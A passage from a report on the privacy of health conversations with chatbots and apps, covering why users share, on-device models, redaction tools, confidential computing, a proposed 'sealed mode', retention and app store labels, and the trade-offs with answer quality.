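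Many people also use chatbots to get more privacy from other people. In KFF's poll, 36% of users said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. Pew found that 35% of chatbot users turned to chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Someone may reasonably prefer to tell a distant company about a drinking problem than to tell their husband or family doctor, because privacy can mean different things in different relationships.

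False beliefs about legal protection are a weaker explanation for sharing than they first seem. If people shared mainly because they thought the law protected them, those who knew it didn't should share less. Vecchione and colleagues found that participants who knew a lot about companies' data practices were not reliably more concerned or more careful. Their sample was small, but many people in Tran's larger one also discussed health while doubting that their chats would stay private. The mistaken belief that HIPAA applies may still strongly affect the people who hold it. Researchers could test this by telling half of a group of users that HIPAA does not apply and comparing what the two halves type afterwards, but none of these studies did so.

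Some people have given up on protecting their privacy. Five of Kwesi's participants took no precautions because they thought protection was pointless, and one assumed that the company behind ChatGPT probably sold whatever she told it. One of Vecchione's participants reasoned that if companies were going to use her data anyway, she might as well benefit. Polls are bad at detecting this resignation, because a resigned person might tell KFF that they are very concerned, or that they are not concerned at all because they no longer expect anything better.

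Some users share willingly. In Kwesi's study, 11 participants took no precautions. Five of them hoped their conversations would improve the AI and help other people, and seven saw possible harm but thought the immediate relief mattered more. Many of the "somewhat concerned" people in the polls may likewise have decided that a useful answer outweighed a mild worry.

It is also hard to predict from someone's stated attitudes what they will agree to share. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine AI models descriptions of 1,000 participants from five earlier privacy studies, including those by Tran and by Liu, and had the models predict each person's answers to questions about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, and privacy attitudes were often not the most useful information for making the predictions. This is limited evidence about people, because the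 models may be poor at the task and most of the answers they predicted were about hypothetical sharing.

The last explanation is a lack of usable controls. Vecchione and colleagues argue that users' choices depend on what the platforms offer, and that warning people about risks will do little if they have no better option. The British survey seems to count against this, because it shows that many people don't use the settings they already have. Both could be true if those settings don't address what people fear. For example, turning off the use of their data for training would do little for the 13 participants in Kwesi's study who feared disclosure to employers, insurers and other outsiders.

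Nine participants wanted the chatbot to recognise a conversation about mental health and offer more privacy then. One of them noted that a person in crisis will not stop to turn on a VPN. That is a good argument for a prompt, but people often ask interviewers for features they later ignore. None of these studies measured how many real users accept such a prompt.

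## Protective measures and the evidence for them

Most precautions that users take on their own still leave the company with the text they entered. Developers, AI companies and app stores can do more, either by building a product so that the company never receives readable text or by limiting what the company does with it. Limits are far more common, but they depend on the company following them.

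### Models that run on the phone

A language model that runs on the phone processes messages there, so they don't pass through the app company's server, the model provider or the cloud firm. Since September 2025, Apple has let app developers use the small model built into recent iPhones, and the journaling app Stoic uses it to write prompts based on the user's latest entries. Google's MedGemma, a family of free medical models for developers, includes versions small enough to work offline.

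Models that run on a user's own device give worse answers than large hosted ones. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its free downloadable models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that doctors helped to write and mark. The one small enough to run on a good laptop scored about 43%, while o3, one of OpenAI's best hosted models at the time, scored about 60%. Models that run on phones are usually even smaller. Small models have improved since then, but so have large ones.

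An app that runs its AI model on the phone can still contain trackers. For example, a mood diary could generate every reply on the phone and still send an advertising firm data on which screen the user had open.

### Removing details before sending

A filter in the browser or on the phone can remove personal details from a message before it goes to the chatbot, but the company still receives the rest. Rescriber, a browser extension, marks personal details in a message and offers to replace each one with a placeholder or a vaguer term. Jijie Zhou and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2025 that it helped 12 test users disclose less. The users rated a version that ran on a small model about as highly as one that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. This matters because a filter that relies on a large company's model has to send that company the original text.

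*Beyond PII* tested whether Rescriber could stop a model from inferring a trait, and it did badly. Wang and colleagues report success rates of 24% with placeholders and 12% with vaguer terms, but only for the 78% of texts in which Rescriber found something to change. Across all the texts, the rates were about 19% and 9%. In one text, replacing "my wife" with a placeholder worked, but when it was replaced with "a family member", the model still concluded that the writer was probably married. This test was harder than the task Rescriber was designed for, which was to catch explicit details.

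ChatGPT did better, but the user would have to send OpenAI the original text and point out the trait to hide.

The rewrites appeared to lose little meaning. Most scored above 0.9 for similarity to the original, where 1 means nearly identical. But the score measures how alike the words are, and none of the texts asked for medical advice. Changing "warfarin" to "a medicine" would barely lower the score, but a chatbot that isn't told someone takes this blood thinner might suggest ibuprofen, and the combination can cause dangerous bleeding.

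### Processing that the company cannot read

Ordinary encryption protects a message only until it reaches the company's server, which has to decrypt it to answer. Confidential computing decrypts and processes the message in a protected part of the server's memory that the server's operator cannot read. The phone first checks a signed statement from the server's processor about which software is running there, then encrypts the message so that only that software can open it. If the software deletes the text after replying, the company's staff cannot read it, a thief cannot copy it later and the company has no copy to give a court.

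Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points to two systems that already work this way for ordinary consumers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has handled some of the iPhone's AI requests since 2024, and Apple lets outsiders inspect the system's software. Meta's Private Processing, from 2025, lets people use AI on WhatsApp messages without WhatsApp being able to read them. Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

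The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's system in 2025 and found that the timing of requests could in some conditions help to identify a user, a risk Google considered low. The same year, a team at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, defeated the protection in AMD and Intel server chips with a $50 device fitted between the processor and its memory. An attacker would need to open the server, which most criminals could not do. Data centre staff could, and they are among the people this technology should keep out.

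The company also can no longer see misuse or notice when its chatbot gives dangerous advice. Continuing a conversation is harder too, because if the system does not keep messages, the phone has to store the history and send it again. Some companies protect only the stored copy of a chat. Proton, a Swiss firm known for encrypted email, encrypts saved chats in its chatbot Lumo so that it cannot read them, but its servers still have to read each message to answer it.

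### Sealed mode

Christakis's sealed mode would combine technical barriers with limits on the company. Users would enter it through a labelled section of the chatbot, such as "Health & Wellbeing — Sealed". Staff could read conversations there only if they met set criteria, such as a serious safety alert, and not for routine quality checks. A permanent log would record each access. With the user's permission, the chatbot could keep a health profile of age range, conditions, medicines and allergies, but use it only in that section.

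This differs from the temporary chats that many chatbots already offer. A temporary chat isn't saved in the user's history and normally isn't used for training, but companies rarely promise that staff won't read it. The chatbot also can't draw on it in later conversations, which is a drawback for someone managing a long illness.

| Part of sealed mode | Who had it in March 2026 | Health in ChatGPT now |
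|---|---|---|
| No training | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Perplexity; Amazon in part | Connected records only |
| No advertising | OpenAI, Anthropic; Amazon in part | Connected records only |
| Separate memory | OpenAI, Perplexity | Only in projects kept from the January version or set up by the user |
| Strict retention | None; Perplexity in part | No fixed limit; synced records go within 30 days of disconnection |
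| Little human review | None in full; OpenAI and Amazon mentioned limits | No detailed limits |
| Encryption against the company | None | No |

The middle column is based on Christakis's comparison, and the last column on OpenAI's November notice and its help page. In March, OpenAI met more of the standard than any of the others, but it has since moved away from that standard. Anthropic had no separate space or memory, but it limited collection by having Claude request only the types of record relevant to a question.

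Christakis expects the objection that people would use sealed mode to hide abuse. The paper proposes that the chatbot refuse requests unrelated to health in that mode and run narrow automatic checks, for example for an imminent risk of suicide. Confining sealed mode to health would be awkward, because someone whose depression began with a violent partner or a dismissal from work needs to discuss those too, and a refusal would send them back to the unprotected chat. The safety checks are also hard to reconcile with the encryption. If the company can't read a conversation, the checks have to run inside the protected memory, and alerting a human means releasing some of the text.

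Outsiders would also need a way to verify the protections. Christakis considers companies' own declarations, a technical standard and certification by regulators, but does not choose among them. Declarations are quick, but users already have them.

### What happened to the separate space

OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is the closest thing to a large test of a separate space for health conversations. The January version suggested moving to that space when a user raised a health topic elsewhere, but early users still had most of their health conversations outside it, and OpenAI dropped the requirement to use it.

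This evidence comes from a company that benefits from combining data, and early users had joined to connect their records rather than to talk in confidence. It is still a serious problem for sealed mode, because a protected section does not cover conversations that start elsewhere. Perplexity's product switches to health mode automatically when it detects a health question. This would protect more conversations, but it would require scanning all of them. Protecting every chat by default would avoid both problems, but the company would lose the most training data and advertising income.

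Short retention periods also have exceptions. According to Christakis, Google can keep Gemini chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Anthropic can keep conversations that its safety software flags for up to two years, and the scores that explain the flag for up to seven. These copies help the companies detect abuse, but users normally cannot find out whether a copy of their chats exists.

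Promises about advertising can be narrow too. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026, it said that none would appear in chats about health. This didn't limit the information it could use to choose advertisements shown elsewhere. By default, OpenAI personalised them, drawing on past chats and saved memories if memory was on.

### Fixes by developers

Removing a tracker stops the analytics or advertising firm behind it from collecting data through the app, and users lose nothing they would notice. The developer loses crash reports or usage figures but can collect these on its own server. Moving an access key from the app to the server would have prevented the security flaw in the life coach app Rocky. The phone would ask Rocky's server to generate the speech, and the server would call Amazon. Amazon would still receive the text, but someone who unpacked the app would find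 no key. This would add a slight delay and increase the server bill. A database rule that lets users open only their own records keeps strangers out and adds almost no delay or expense.

Wairimu and Iwaya advise developers to check third-party components and to plan for likely attacks before release. Checking components would have helped Limbic, where one had added an unnecessary permission. Nobody has measured how much following such advice improves app safety.

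Developers seem to act faster on exposed databases than on trackers. Confidant Health secured its database within an hour of a researcher's report, but few of the developers that Georgiou's team wrote to about trackers and permissions replied in the first few days. Exposed therapy notes are an obvious emergency, while a tracker may be doing what the developer installed it to do. Correcting a privacy policy is also easier than changing an app. Hapday's developer updated its policy to name its analytics services, but this did not by itself stop data from leaving the phone.

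### App store rules and labels

Apple and Google can impose a rule on every developer in their stores, but enforcement is patchy. Google Play requires health apps to have a public privacy policy that covers data sharing, security, retention and deletion. Wairimu and Iwaya found that 11 of their 16 chatbots (69%) met the requirements. Two of the other five were in the store without a publicly accessible policy. Wairimu and Iwaya also cite a study by Verderame and colleagues in which only 46 of 5,057 Android apps (0.9%) fully complied. The gap is too wide to come only from the choice of apps, so the two teams probably applied the rules differently.

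Privacy labels are not reliable either. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular Google Play apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. In 2022 Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared the labels of iPhone apps with what the apps did. Developers of about a fifth of the apps had told Apple that the apps collected no data, but around 80% of those apps contained a tracker's code, and about two-thirds contacted a tracking company as soon as they started. Neither study focused on health apps, and both are several years old.

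The stores already hold the code of every app, so they could scan it for trackers and compare the results with the label before approving an update. Scanners raise false alarms, which would delay some honest developers. But the store would only need to ask the developer about a mismatch, and developers such as Limbic's would have learned about the problem before their users did.

### Warnings, notices and deletion tools

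Of the five general chatbots Christakis examined in February 2026, only Gemini warned users on the chat screen not to enter confidential information. DeepSeek gave similar advice in its privacy policy, which few people read. Such a warning takes the company little effort and restricts only the user. An EU taskforce on ChatGPT objected that these warnings can shift responsibility onto users, which is a fair criticism when the product otherwise encourages people to confide in it.

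A warning is more useful when it points to a particular detail and offers to change it. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users’ Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, built a panel that lets people disguise a single detail or every detail of the same type. Participants used it while writing emails or searching documents and did not know that the study was about privacy, so the conditions were closer to real use than Wang's survey. But the sensitive details came with the tasks, so participants had less reason to protect them than to protect their own.

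Survey research by Joseph Turow, cited by Kwesi and colleagues, found that 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy does not share their information. Even a clearly written policy might therefore falsely reassure people who never open it. No study described here has measured whether a clearer notice changes what people type into a health chatbot.

Deletion tools reduce what a thief or court can later obtain, and users lose only their history. The tools would work better if companies told users which copies remain, such as Gemini's reviewed chats. Companies should also tell users what feedback buttons do. Christakis found that with at least two providers, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down can allow a whole conversation to be used for training even if the user has opted out.

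### Do the protections make answers worse?

One argument for connecting health records to chatbots is safety. Christakis, who accepts this argument, cites researchers who argue that general advice can be harmful if it ignores a person's medicines, allergies or existing conditions. People also leave out relevant facts when they type, so a chatbot that can read the record may catch an interaction the user did not know to mention.

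This is plausible, but at the July launch an OpenAI executive told reporters that the company was still evaluating how well the model answered with connected data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Records can also be misleading because, as OpenAI warns, a medicine may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. Connected records also make it easy to use AI to interpret pathology results, which 49% of doctors opposed in a 2026 American Medical Association survey, although 68% were comfortable with patients asking AI about medication.

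Most of the protections do not make the chatbot's answers worse. Bans on training, advertising and routine staff access apply after the chatbot has replied, so a company can offer all three without limiting what the model reads. Encrypted processing also lets the model read the full text.

Withholding information from the model can protect privacy but make the advice worse. Names, addresses and record numbers rarely affect medical advice, so a filter can remove them safely. Age, sex, job and travel often do matter. A farm worker with a fever may need different advice from an office worker, but in a small village, "farm worker" may be enough to identify someone. A filter can't tell whether to remove such details without knowing the question. If the chatbot explained why it was asking for them, the user could decide whether to share them.

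Separate memory also has a drawback. With a fully separate health profile, ChatGPT could not take a food allergy into account when suggesting a restaurant. Letting the user share only the allergy with other chats would solve this without also releasing a psychiatric history.

Limits on human review are harder to reconcile with safety, because staff who read real conversations can find bad medical advice that prepared tests miss. Companies could ask users to volunteer their conversations, or let them submit particular answers for checking. Companies would learn less this way than from random samples, and people with the most sensitive problems would probably be the least likely to volunteer.
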